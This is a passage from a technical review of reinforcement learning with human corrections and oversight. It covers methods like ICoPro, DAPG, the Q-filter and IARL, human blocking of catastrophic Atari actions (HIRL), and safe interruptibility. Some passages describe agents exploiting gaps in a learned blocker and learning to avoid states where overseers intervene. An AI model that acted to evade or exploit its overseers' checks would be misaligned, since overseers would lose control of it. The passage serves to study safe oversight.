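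The labeller corrects at most 1% of the agent's steps. For the remaining states, ICoPro uses *pseudo-labels*. At the end of fine-tuning, it saves a copy of the network as the target network, and the pseudo-label for an unlabelled state is the action with the highest Q-value under this copy. ICoPro applies the margin loss to pseudo-labels in the same way as to human labels.

Suppose the copy assigns the highest value to steering left in an unlabelled state near the van. During propagation, a proxy reward for speed raises the current network's value for holding straight to 0.90, while its value for steering left is 0.86. The pseudo-label produces a loss of 0.90 + 0.05 − 0.86 = 0.09, which pushes the network back towards steering left. This loss preserves what the network has generalised from the labels, including its mistakes, because nobody has checked the pseudo-labels. In most tasks ICoPro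 goes through the data twice and refreshes the copy in between, so improvements learned from reward can change the pseudo-labels.

The total loss in this phase is

L = L₁ + L_n + 0.5 · L_label + 0.5 · L_pseudo

where L₁ and L_n are the one-step and multi-step TD losses. The weights are fixed, and ICoPro does not try to work out whether the labeller or the reward is right in a given state. A designer who distrusts one of them can change its weight.

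In these formulas, the label loss has a constant gradient with respect to the Q-values until the required margin is met, whereas the gradient of the squared TD error grows with the error. Rewards that strongly contradict a label can therefore outweigh it more easily than rewards that contradict it slightly. However, ICoPro draws batches of equal size from the few labelled states and the many recorded transitions, so it uses each label far more often than an ordinary transition.

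### Results with simulated labellers

Jiang and colleagues ran most of their tests with simulated labellers in ten Atari games and a highway-driving simulator. Each labeller was an agent trained earlier with Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several improvements. In each clip, the labeller corrected the step where the learner's action lost the most value according to the labeller's Q-values.

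The Atari proxy reward kept only the sign of each change in score. In *Hero*, rescuing a miner earns 1,000 points and shooting a creature earns 50, but both counted as 1. The table gives average game scores for four games with the larger label budget.

| | *Seaquest* | *Boxing* | *Frostbite* | *Hero* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Simulated labeller | 1,072 | 66.1 | 5,648 | 26,866 |
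| Proxy reward only (Rainbow) | 707 | 2.0 | 2,766 | 19,414 |
| Labels only (behaviour cloning) | 758 | 21.4 | 3,410 | 14,289 |
| Labels only (adapted HG-DAgger) | 790 | 25.0 | 3,207 | 13,259 |
| Adapted DQfD | 1,155 | 41.7 | 4,176 | 17,814 |
| ICoPro without fine-tuning | 1,234 | 51.8 | 4,713 | 8,398 |
| ICoPro without pseudo-labels | 1,214 | 48.2 | 3,874 | 17,805 |
| ICoPro | 1,275 | 61.5 | 4,818 | 23,344 |

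In all four games, ICoPro did better than agents that learned from only one of the two signals. The adapted DQfD, which used the same labels and reward but had no fine-tuning phase or pseudo-labels, came fairly close to ICoPro in *Seaquest* but fell well behind in *Boxing* and *Hero*. Fine-tuning mattered most in *Hero*, where removing it cut the score by almost two-thirds.

An adaptation of PVP scored lower than ICoPro in every game in the main comparison. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to PVP's fixed Q-value targets of 1 and −1, which do not fit games with different reward scales. PVP's designers intended it for live takeovers, so this result is little evidence of how well it works in that setting.

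With fewer labels, results were less consistent. In *Boxing*, 500 labels gave nearly the same average score as 2,000, but scores varied far more between runs. In *Hero*, ICoPro with 8,000 labels scored 17,863, less than Rainbow scored with none.

Jiang and colleagues also compared ICoPro with the published results of ActionImitation, a method that uses advised actions to fill the replay buffer. ICoPro needed 375 labels and 375,000 steps to match its labeller in *Pong*, compared with ActionImitation's 10,000 labels and 3 million steps. The difference was much smaller in *Enduro*, with 8,000 labels and 2 million steps for ICoPro and 10,000 labels and 3 million steps for ActionImitation.

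In the highway driving task, the agents trained for 150,000 steps with 1,500 labels. ICoPro quickly reached the labeller's level under proxy rewards of varying quality. With reward alone, learning was unstable and often settled on a worse policy. The adapted DQfD did about as well as ICoPro, and removing fine-tuning or pseudo-labels made little difference. The car had only five actions, compared with 18 in the harder Atari games.

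### Wrong labels and human labellers

To test how ICoPro handles errors, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the corrective actions with random ones. Performance held up well when less than 25% of these actions were random. It fell at 50%, but the agents still did significantly better than labellers that acted at random half the time. Random mistakes are probably easier to overcome than consistent ones, because they do not all push the agent towards the same wrong action.

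A harder test used weaker labellers, which also chose the wrong moments to correct. In *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21, the worst labeller scored about −15, but the agent it corrected still scored above 10. The proxy reward made up for much of the bad advice. However, more labels from a poor labeller could lower the agent's score.

ICoPro more often approached the performance of competent labellers than exceeded it. Among the seven games in the main comparison, its average score was higher than the labeller's only in *Seaquest*, where the difference was smaller than the variation in the labeller's scores.

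In a smaller study, people labelled three tasks, giving fewer than 500 labels for each. In *Seaquest*, they wanted the agent to rescue divers, which the proxy reward did not encourage correctly. The agent rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeller and 2.1 for a policy cloned from the same human labels. It needed about 100,000 steps, while the simulated labeller had trained for 4.6 million. This is the most direct evidence that a few corrections can teach something the reward leaves out.

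In the highway task, people asked for fast driving and overtaking, and the only reward was a penalty for crashing. The agent averaged a speed of 29.0, close to the maximum of 30, but crashed in 22% of its drives. The cloned policy drove more slowly and crashed in 41% of its drives. In *Pong*, the agent scored 7.8 and the cloned policy scored −11.3.

The labeller does not have to watch all of the training, but labelling still takes time. If reviewing a clip and choosing an action took ten seconds, 500 labels would take about 83 minutes, and the 8,000 labels in the larger *Seaquest* test would take about 22 hours.

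### From buttons to steering angles

DQfD and ICoPro both require a finite list of actions, because computing the margin loss means finding the highest-valued alternative to the person's choice. A robot arm or a steering wheel has a continuous range of actions. Luo and colleagues' ReF-HIL instead compares the robot's actions just before an intervention with a single reference action from a policy trained on successful attempts. A ranking loss lowers the value of the robot's actions unless it is already below the reference action's value by at least the penalty for one step. Unlike DQfD's margin loss, this loss does not change the value of the preferred action.

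Untried actions remain a problem in this setting. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes cloning a person's interventions as stable but conservative, while a policy that freely maximises Q-values drifts towards actions outside the data, whose values the critic overestimates. A similar trade-off arises when policy-gradient methods add an imitation term to the policy's loss.

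## Imitation losses added to policy updates: DAPG and its successors

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the imitation loss can be the squared difference between the agent's angle and the person's, which requires no list of alternative actions. The policy is then trained both to earn reward and to stay close to the person's actions, and a weight λ on the imitation loss sets the balance.

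Suppose that at some point before the van the person steers 10° to the left, although the best angle is 14°. Let an angle a have a Q-value of 0.86 − 0.001(a − 14)², so that the person's angle is worth 0.844. A policy that maximises

Q(s, a) − λ(a − 10)²

settles at 11° if λ = 0.003, at 13.1° if λ = 0.0003, and at 14° only if λ = 0. With a fixed weight, the policy never reaches the best angle, however long it trains. Early in training, however, the critic's estimates are mostly wrong, and the imitation loss may be the only thing moving the angle in a useful direction. A large weight therefore speeds up early learning but can hold the final policy near the person's level. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tried several ways of getting the first effect without the second.

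### DAPG: a weight that fades

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, reduced the weight on a fixed schedule. Their method, DAPG (Demo Augmented Policy Gradient), trained a simulated robot hand with 24 joints. It first clones a policy from 25 demonstrations and then improves it with a policy gradient that has a second term for the demonstrations:

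g = Σ_policy ∇log π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ_demos ∇log π(a|s) · w_k

In both sums, ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make action a more probable in state s. The first sum covers the policy's latest attempts. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the amount by which an action's Q-value exceeds the average for the policy's own actions in that state, so better-than-average actions become more probable and worse ones less so. The second sum covers the demonstrations and makes every demonstrated action more probable, with the weight

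w_k = λ₀ · λ₁ᵏ · max A

Here k is the number of training iterations so far and max A is the largest advantage in the latest batch of attempts. With λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95, DAPG starts by treating each demonstrated action as if its advantage were a tenth of max A. The factor λ₀λ₁ᵏ halves about every 14 iterations and falls to about 0.0006 after 100.

The schedule assumes that the demonstrated actions are initially at least as good as the policy's own. Once the policy performs about as well as the demonstrator, more imitation would only bias the gradient. But the weight shrinks at the same rate whether or not the policy has caught up. Weighting each demonstrated action by its actual advantage would avoid this, but estimating that advantage requires extra trials or assumptions.

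Rajeswaran and colleagues kept using the demonstrations after the cloning stage because different parts of them become useful at different times. In a hammering task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but rarely swung it close to the nail. The policy could benefit from the demonstrated swing only after reinforcement learning had made the grasp reliable.

The table gives the simulated robot time each method needed to reach 90% success. DAPG received a reward only for completing the task. With that reward, the same policy-gradient method without demonstrations failed on every task except the pen, so in the main comparison it received a hand-designed reward for partial progress.

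| Task | DAPG | No demonstrations, hand-designed reward | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball to a target | 5.8 hours | 98 hours | 17 times |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 hours | 50 hours | 8 times |
| Opening a door | 4.7 hours | 16 hours | 3.5 times |
| Turning a pen in the hand | 3.3 hours | 96 hours | 29 times |

The largest speed-up, on the pen task, is the least informative about human teaching because the demonstrations came from a policy that had already trained for many iterations with a hand-designed reward. The 3.3 hours do not include that training. People did not provide the demonstrations because they found the task hard to demonstrate in virtual reality without a sense of touch.

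DAPG also learned much faster than DDPGfD, a method that stores demonstrations in the replay buffer of an actor-critic algorithm. Its policies handled objects of unfamiliar size and weight better than policies trained without demonstrations. They were less robust to new positions. In a pilot study for *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a DAPG policy succeeded in moving a ball more than 95% of the time within the 0.3-metre-wide area it had trained in, but only 69% of the time in one 0.5 metres wide. The original experiments were all in simulation, but *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later showed that DAPG could speed up learning on real robot hands.

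The second term's contribution is less clear. On three of the four tasks, cloning followed by an ordinary policy gradient did about as well as full DAPG. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) likewise reported high success rates for DAPG and for cloning followed by plain reinforcement learning. Much of DAPG's speed therefore came from starting from a cloned policy.

### Imitating only where the critic prefers the person's action

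Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, found that starting from a cloned policy did not help in their experiments at OpenAI. They trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks with an off-policy actor-critic method, unlike DAPG. When they cloned the actor and then started reinforcement learning, the cloned behaviour disappeared in the first round of training, because the critic had not learned anything yet and the actor was adjusting its actions to the critic's arbitrary values. DAPG is less exposed to this problem because it estimates advantages from the current policy's own attempts. Still, *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), a study of power-plant scheduling, calls it a recurring observation that fine-tuning can erode an initial policy before the value estimates are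 reliable.

Nair and colleagues instead kept an imitation loss in the actor's updates throughout training. Each batch contained 1,024 ordinary transitions and 128 from demonstrations, and the imitation loss applied only to the latter. To keep this loss from holding the actor near the demonstrator's level, they added a condition, now known as the *Q-filter*:

L_BC = Σ (π(s) − a_human)² · 1[Q(s, a_human) > Q(s, π(s))]

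The last factor is 1 if the critic gives the person's action a higher value than the actor's, and 0 otherwise. In the steering example, steering 2° is worth 0.716 and the person's 10° is worth 0.844, so the imitation loss pulls the agent towards 10°. Once the agent steers slightly more than 10°, its angle is worth more than the person's, so the loss switches off and the critic alone guides the agent to 14°. Unlike DAPG's schedule, the filter can switch the loss off in states the agent has mastered while keeping it on in others.

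The experimenters recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. They compared their method with cloning and with Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), a technique that also stores each failed attempt as a success at reaching whatever state it ended in. In some runs, they also started some training episodes partway through a demonstration, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a real robot. The table gives success rates. The first block was always already in place, so stacking two blocks took one move.

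| Blocks | Reward given | Q-filter method | With mid-demonstration starts | Cloning | HER | Cloning, then HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | On completion | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3 | On completion | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4 | On completion | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4 | For each block | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | For each block | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6 | For each block | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

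The results for the taller towers are weak evidence because Nair and colleagues ran each method only twice for four and five blocks and once for six. The difference at three blocks, with five runs per method, is too large to be due to chance. The agent took about a million steps, equivalent to six hours on a real robot, to learn the simpler task of lifting a single block to a target, which HER alone never learned.

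Removing the imitation loss but keeping the demonstrations in the replay buffer roughly halved the speed of learning with three blocks and made the agent fail completely with taller towers. In the four-block task, the agent learned to add one block and then stop, because another move could knock over blocks already earning reward. The imitation loss had prevented this by training the agent to continue. Removing only the filter slowed learning with three blocks but had mixed effects with more.

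The filter depends on the critic, which is least accurate at the start, when the agent most needs demonstrations. If an untrained critic valued the 2° angle at 0.90, the filter would switch off imitation and leave the agent heading for the van. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) compared the filter with a gradually decreasing weight and found the filter worse in every test. It suggested the critic's early errors and the abrupt switch between imitating and not imitating as possible causes. *SCAPE* (2021) also warned that the switching can make the gradient oscillate and keep the policy from converging, but it still used a filter. Its demonstrations were imperfect, and reducing the weight over time would not have stopped the agent from copying their mistakes.

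A later method replaces the switch with a graded weight. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, trained several critics and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. One version of their method, SPReD, sets the weight to the estimated probability that the person's action is better:

p = Φ( (Q̄_human − Q̄_agent) / √(σ²_human + σ²_agent) )

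Q̄ is the critics' average estimate, σ is the spread of their estimates, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the agent steers 7°, its action is worth 0.811, compared with 0.844 for the person's. With a spread of 0.05 for each, p is 0.68, so the imitation loss applies at about two-thirds strength. When the critics' estimates are very uncertain, p is close to 0.5, so the imitation loss still applies at about half strength. After the same number of steps on one block-stacking task, SPReD succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 6.4% for an earlier method.

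### Learning from takeovers with a policy gradient

In all of these methods, the person finishes demonstrating before reinforcement learning begins. In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used a method they called IARL to train a drone to fly around obstacles while an expert could take over at any time.

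Wang and colleagues fitted the expert's actions into an on-policy method by treating the mixed behaviour policy of agent and expert as the policy to improve. Changing the agent's parameters does not affect what the expert does during a takeover, so those steps contribute nothing to the policy gradient and IARL leaves them out. Omitting them is accurate if the expert would always or never intervene in a given state, but can introduce large errors where the expert intervenes only some of the time. Wang and colleagues found these errors acceptable in practice.

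IARL also subtracts 5 from the reward for every step under the expert's control. A step earns at most 7, when the drone flies towards the goal at 0.2 metres per second. With IARL's discount factor of 0.96, a ten-step takeover lowers the discounted return by 42 from the step where it begins, and by 28 from ten steps earlier. The gradient therefore favours turning away from an obstacle well before the expert has to act.

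This teaches the drone to avoid takeovers, but not how to fly in the states where they happen. IARL therefore adds an imitation loss for those states. With I = 1 during a takeover, as before, the loss is

L = −Σ_{I=0} A(s, a) · log π(a|s) + α Σ_{I=1} (μ(s) − a_human)²

where μ(s) is the policy's average action and α is 2. The value of α never decreases. But each iteration uses newly collected flights, so as the drone needs fewer takeovers, fewer steps contribute to the imitation loss. Its influence fades with the agent's progress and needs no schedule. If the expert keeps intervening unnecessarily, however, the agent also keeps learning to copy those interventions.

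In the simulated tests, the expert was a program that took its actions from a route planner and decided when to intervene using a classifier trained on 50,000 frames of people supervising a half-trained drone. Each learning method had up to a million frames of training data. In test flights without the expert, policies trained by cloning crashed 40% of the time, DAgger policies 24%, and policies trained by reinforcement learning alone 22.5%. IARL policies did not crash in the last five rounds of testing, which used the same ten obstacle layouts, although their training data contained no collisions. They also kept the drone further from obstacles than policies trained by reinforcement learning alone, which took riskier routes to gain reward. IARL still earned more reward on average.

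Without the imitation loss, IARL crashed in 42% of unassisted flights, more often than any other method. The same policies performed acceptably when the expert could take over. They had learned to avoid dangerous situations most of the time, but not how to recover from them.

Wang and colleagues then trained a real drone with a human operator. They started from the policy trained in simulation and adjusted it using 100,000 frames of expert flying, nearly three hours at ten frames a second. The operator intervened much less often as training went on, but still more often than in simulation, where the expert controlled less than 1% of steps. The real sensors were noisier, and up to 0.4 seconds passed between an observation and the drone's response. It was too dangerous to test the real drone without the operator, so the experiment does not show how well it would have flown alone.

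### Cycle-of-Learning: testing each part of the loss

The Cycle-of-Learning project combined demonstrations, takeovers and reinforcement learning in stages. In the 2018 drone-landing experiment, Goecks and colleagues used only demonstrations and takeovers. Four people trained the drone for 20 episodes each, and the resulting policies landed the drone successfully in 90% of tests, compared with 76% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations. On average, each person supplied about 1,575 steps of data, or two and a half minutes at the controls. A reinforcement-learning agent with the same four controls and no human help could not complete the task after 1,000 episodes.

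Those policies learned entirely by imitation. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, added an actor-critic algorithm with the loss

L = L_BC + L_A + L_Q + 0.00001 · (L2_actor + L2_critic)

L_BC is the squared difference between the actor's action and the person's. L_A is the negative of the critic's value for the actor's action, and L_Q is the critic's one-step TD error. The last terms penalise large network weights, as in DQfD. Cycle-of-Learning trains with this loss for 20,000 updates on demonstrations alone, then keeps using it throughout reinforcement learning. The actor and critic are therefore both partly trained before the agent starts to act, whereas the cloned agent in the block-stacking experiments started with an untrained critic. During reinforcement learning, a quarter of each batch comes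 from the person and the rest from the agent.

In this design, a person can intervene during training, and the new data are added to the demonstrations. The published tests used only recorded demonstrations, so they show how the loss works but not how well it handles takeovers. According to Goecks's dissertation, *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), the tests used 20 human demonstrations and five million training steps for a simulated moon lander, and five demonstrations and 500,000 steps for landing a drone in gusty wind.

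Goecks and colleagues tested the method on the moon lander with parts removed or replaced one at a time. The table shows average reward over all of training, which favours methods that learn early. DDPG is the actor-critic algorithm that Cycle-of-Learning builds on.

| Method | Average reward ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Full Cycle-of-Learning | 262 ± 23 |
| No training before the agent acts | 253 ± 47 |
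| Prioritised replay instead of a fixed quarter | 245 ± 38 |
| DDPG without demonstrations | 153 ± 69 |
| DAPG | 128 ± 37 |
| Cloning only (tested after training) | −49 ± 28 |
| Cloning, then DDPG | −57 ± 50 |
| No imitation loss | −106 ± 197 |

Without initial training on demonstrations, the agent began well below the cloned policy but caught up with the full method after several hundred thousand steps. Cloning followed by plain DDPG hardly improved on the cloned policy, much as in the block-stacking experiments.

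The agent without an imitation loss performed as well as the full method for the first few hundred thousand steps, then declined, with several sudden collapses. In this test the imitation loss was most useful late in training, when DAPG has almost phased it out. The difference is probably due to the algorithms. DDPG is prone to instability, and even without demonstrations it lost much of its progress after about four million steps. DAPG's natural policy gradient is more stable, so it has less need of an imitation loss to prevent such declines. However, Goecks and colleagues ran each version only three times, and the results without an imitation loss varied enormously.

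When the moon lander received its reward only at the end of each episode, DDPG without demonstrations made almost no progress, and the version with prioritised replay broke down after about 1.3 million steps. The full Cycle-of-Learning method still improved steadily. In the drone task, DAPG eventually reached a similar level to Cycle-of-Learning but took longer. For these comparisons, Goecks and colleagues gave the demonstrations in DAPG an initial weight of 0.01 instead of the original 0.1, and a decay of 0.99 instead of 0.95.

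Cycle-of-Learning never reduces its imitation weight, yet it far outperformed the cloned policy on the moon lander. It may not have surpassed the person, because a cloned policy makes mistakes that the person would not. The effect of the imitation loss, whose coefficient is 1, also depends on the scale of the rewards. Total rewards on the moon lander are in the hundreds, while the squared difference between two thruster commands is only a few units, so the critic probably influenced the actor much more than the imitation loss did once it had learned useful values. The same coefficient could keep the policy much closer to the person's behavior in the drone task, where the reward for a whole episode is at most 1.

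Later methods set the strength of imitation separately for each state. SPReD does this by comparing critics, while SiLRI, which trains robots with human takeovers, uses learned weights. Similar imitation losses are used in language-model training, where another model can supply the corrections.

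## Blocking catastrophic actions: human oversight of Atari agents

A person must be able to do a task to provide actions for an imitation loss. Preventing accidents takes less skill, because even a passenger who cannot drive can see that the car is about to crash. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learning an Atari game and block only its *catastrophic* actions, those the person considered never acceptable, even at the start of training. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. The paper calls the method Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL).

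### A filter between the agent and its environment

HIRL builds on a more general scheme from *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which puts a program between the agent and the environment that can change the agent's actions, observed states and rewards. The program needs no access to the agent's network or learning rule, so it works with any algorithm.

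One example is a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the move, reports that the agent is still in the same square, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent cannot tell whether a person or the environment stopped it.

An overseer with imperfect knowledge can block actions without ruling out the best one. Suppose the overseer's estimate of every Q-value is wrong by at most β, and the program blocks each action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest. The best action remains available, because errors can make it look at most 2β worse than another. Every other action that remains is worth at most 4β less than the best. With β = 0.05 in the van example, the program always blocks holding straight, worth 0, and never blocks steering left, worth 0.86.

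Abel and colleagues tested blocking in *Catcher*, a simplified version of *Pong*, with a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. An agent without blocking eventually learned to stay under the speed limit, but its total return over 400,000 actions was about five times worse than that of an agent with blocking. A program did the blocking, so this experiment did not measure human effort.

### The HIRL loop

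In HIRL, a person does the blocking at first:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The person lets the action through or sends a safe action a* to the game instead.
3. After a block, the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the game's reward, and the game continues from the state that a* has produced.
4. The program stores s and a with a label for whether the person blocked the action.
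5. After 4.5 hours, the experimenters pause the game and train a classifier, the *Blocker*, to predict the label.
6. The Blocker replaces the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training, during which it continues to block and penalise actions.

The correction therefore affects learning through both the executed action and the reward. Since the blocked action's outcome remains unknown, the agent learns the value of proposing that action while an overseer is present.

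The Blocker is a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It blocks the action if the number exceeds a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a safe action, so the experimenters can start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent can learn the game. Saunders and colleagues fixed a rule in each game for which safe action to substitute, so the Blocker did not learn this.

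### Results in three games

| | *Pong* | *Space Invaders* | *Road Runner* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent loses a life on level 1 |
| After a block | The paddle moves up | The agent makes the same move without firing | The agent has to choose again |
| Catastrophes without oversight | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) |
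| Catastrophes with HIRL | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 per frame |

The agents in *Pong* and *Road Runner* used A3C, an actor-critic method that runs several copies of the agent in parallel. The agent in *Space Invaders* used DQN with double Q-learning.

Blocking did not appear to slow learning. HIRL agents improved faster and earned much more reward than agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In *Road Runner*, however, the penalized agents sometimes got stuck dying quickly, and the penalties lowered their average reward, so the comparison makes their play look worse than it was.

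All three catastrophes were easy to prevent at the last moment. In *Pong*, the overseer only had to move the paddle up. Losing a point is harder to prevent because it may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. Abel and colleagues noted a similar problem with a fast car, which an overseer can no longer stop once it is about to hit something.

### Why a penalty alone was not enough

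In *Pong*, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best return the agent achieved, so the agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. The penalty-only agent also began with a period of human blocking. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but never stopped causing them.

Saunders and colleagues attributed this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data makes a neural network lose something it learned earlier. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its new experience contains no penalties for going there. Training on other situations changes the same weights and can make the bad action likely again. A3C has no replay buffer, so it cannot train on old penalties again, whereas DQfD keeps its demonstrations permanently.

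To test this explanation, they counted how often the HIRL agent in *Pong* still attempted a catastrophic action, with learning switched on or off. The table shows attempts per episode.

| How the agent picks actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent made fewer attempts at catastrophic actions when learning was switched off, but not when it kept learning and always took the most probable action, which suggests that random choice was not the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning.

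*Space Invaders* is a weaker test of forgetting. A shorter version of *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) plots on the order of 100,000 catastrophes in this game when the agent was penalized but not blocked, and fewer than 100 in *Pong*. The DQN agent's rewards were limited to +1 or −1, so the penalty for shooting a barrier could not outweigh the points the agent could gain afterwards.

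### Where the Blocker failed

The *Pong* Blocker also prevented every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues applied it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The *Road Runner* Blocker was much less reliable. With an early version, deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames, then became almost as frequent as they were without oversight.

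The Blocker had learned from mistakes the agent made early in training, but the agent later reached situations that looked different. The game's reward made this worse, because dying at a certain moment lets the agent repeat part of level 1, where it scores more than on level 2. The agent therefore had an incentive to repeat any such death that the Blocker missed.

Labeling errors caused some of the Blocker's failures. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 training frames and then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That is still one death every 10,000 frames, which is far too many if every death is supposed to be unacceptable.

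### How much labour harder environments would need

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time C as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time a person needs per frame, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of frames the person must watch to see one such example. In *Pong*, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 frames, which gives 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If they had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

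An agent that learns quickly from penalties can make the Blocker harder to train. In *Space Invaders*, after the person blocked shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the other two. Collecting enough examples at those two barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The experimenters avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

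Handing over to the Blocker still saves a great deal of work. The 2018 version reports four hours of labelling for about 40,000 frames of *Space Invaders*, out of 5 million frames of training. At that rate, watching all of the training would take 500 hours. (The paper says 125 hours, but 125 is the ratio of the two frame counts.)

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch that much play. Saunders explained in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that when new dangers appear late in training, the person must either watch throughout or come back whenever the agent meets something new.

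The second option requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The rate can fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable without catastrophic risk and an action the mentor considers safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar states.

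Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn reward and can never restart. After T steps, the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor grows at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall per step would fall to 10% of its initial value after a million steps with two features, but only to 53% with ten. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, so this guarantee would be useless without a much more compact description of the game.

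### Learning a model first

An agent that learns faster has less time to cause accidents. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the next state and reward. A planner used this model to test random action sequences and took the first action of the best one. After 200 episodes, the planner's successful runs provided the starting point for an ordinary policy-gradient agent. A person blocked dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps before a Blocker took over.

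The table shows the number of catastrophes during 1,200 training episodes in two small grid worlds.

| Method | Grid with fire | Island surrounded by water |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

The model-based start alone prevented more catastrophes than the Blocker alone, and the combination worked best. Averaged over four amounts of human labelling on the island task, a Blocker trained on the planner's data made the right decision 88% of the time, compared with 69% for one trained on the policy-gradient agent's data. Both caught about 98% of dangerous actions, so the first was more accurate because it blocked fewer safe actions. The agents had only four actions, and even the best combination did not prevent every catastrophe.

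### What the agent learns from an override

HIRL assigns the penalty to the action the agent chose. A designer could instead record the action the overseer executed and the reward that action earned. This design decision can change the policy the agent learns.

Consider a warehouse robot that is either indoors or outdoors, with a discount factor of 0.5. Indoors, it can sort boxes for a reward of 0.9 or take a parcel outside for a reward of 1. Outdoors, it can bring a box in for a reward of 1 or come in empty-handed for 0. Going in and out forever, carrying something each way, is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while sorting forever is worth 1.8. Now suppose it often rains, and half the time when the robot tries to bring in a box, a person makes it come in empty-handed.

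If Q-learning credits the *executed* action, these overrides affect only the value of coming in empty-handed. Bringing in a box is still worth 2, so going out is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sorting once and then going out is worth 1.9, so the robot learns to go out right away, as it would if nobody ever overrode it.

If Q-learning credits the *chosen* action, bringing in a box appears to earn only 0.5 on average. Its value falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.4, and the value of going out falls to 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7. Sorting forever is worth 1.8, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

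The rewards come from a two-state example by Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if its own policy still converges to the one that would be best if no further interruptions occurred. They proved that Q-learning has this property when it credits the executed action, but that a similar algorithm called Sarsa does not. Sarsa replaces the value of the best next action in the TD target with the value of the next action actually executed:

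Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

When the robot is outdoors, the person sometimes chooses a′. Sarsa therefore averages the value of bringing in a box (1.9) with the value of coming in empty-handed (0.9) and gets 1.4, so the robot again stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, Safe Sarsa, draws a′ from the agent's own policy even when the person executes a different action.

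| Algorithm | Value of going out | Value of sorting | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed action | 2.0 | 1.9 | Go out |
| Q-learning, chosen action | 1.7 | 1.8 | Sort |
| Sarsa | 1.7 | 1.8 | Sort |
| Safe Sarsa | 2.0 | 1.9 | Go out |

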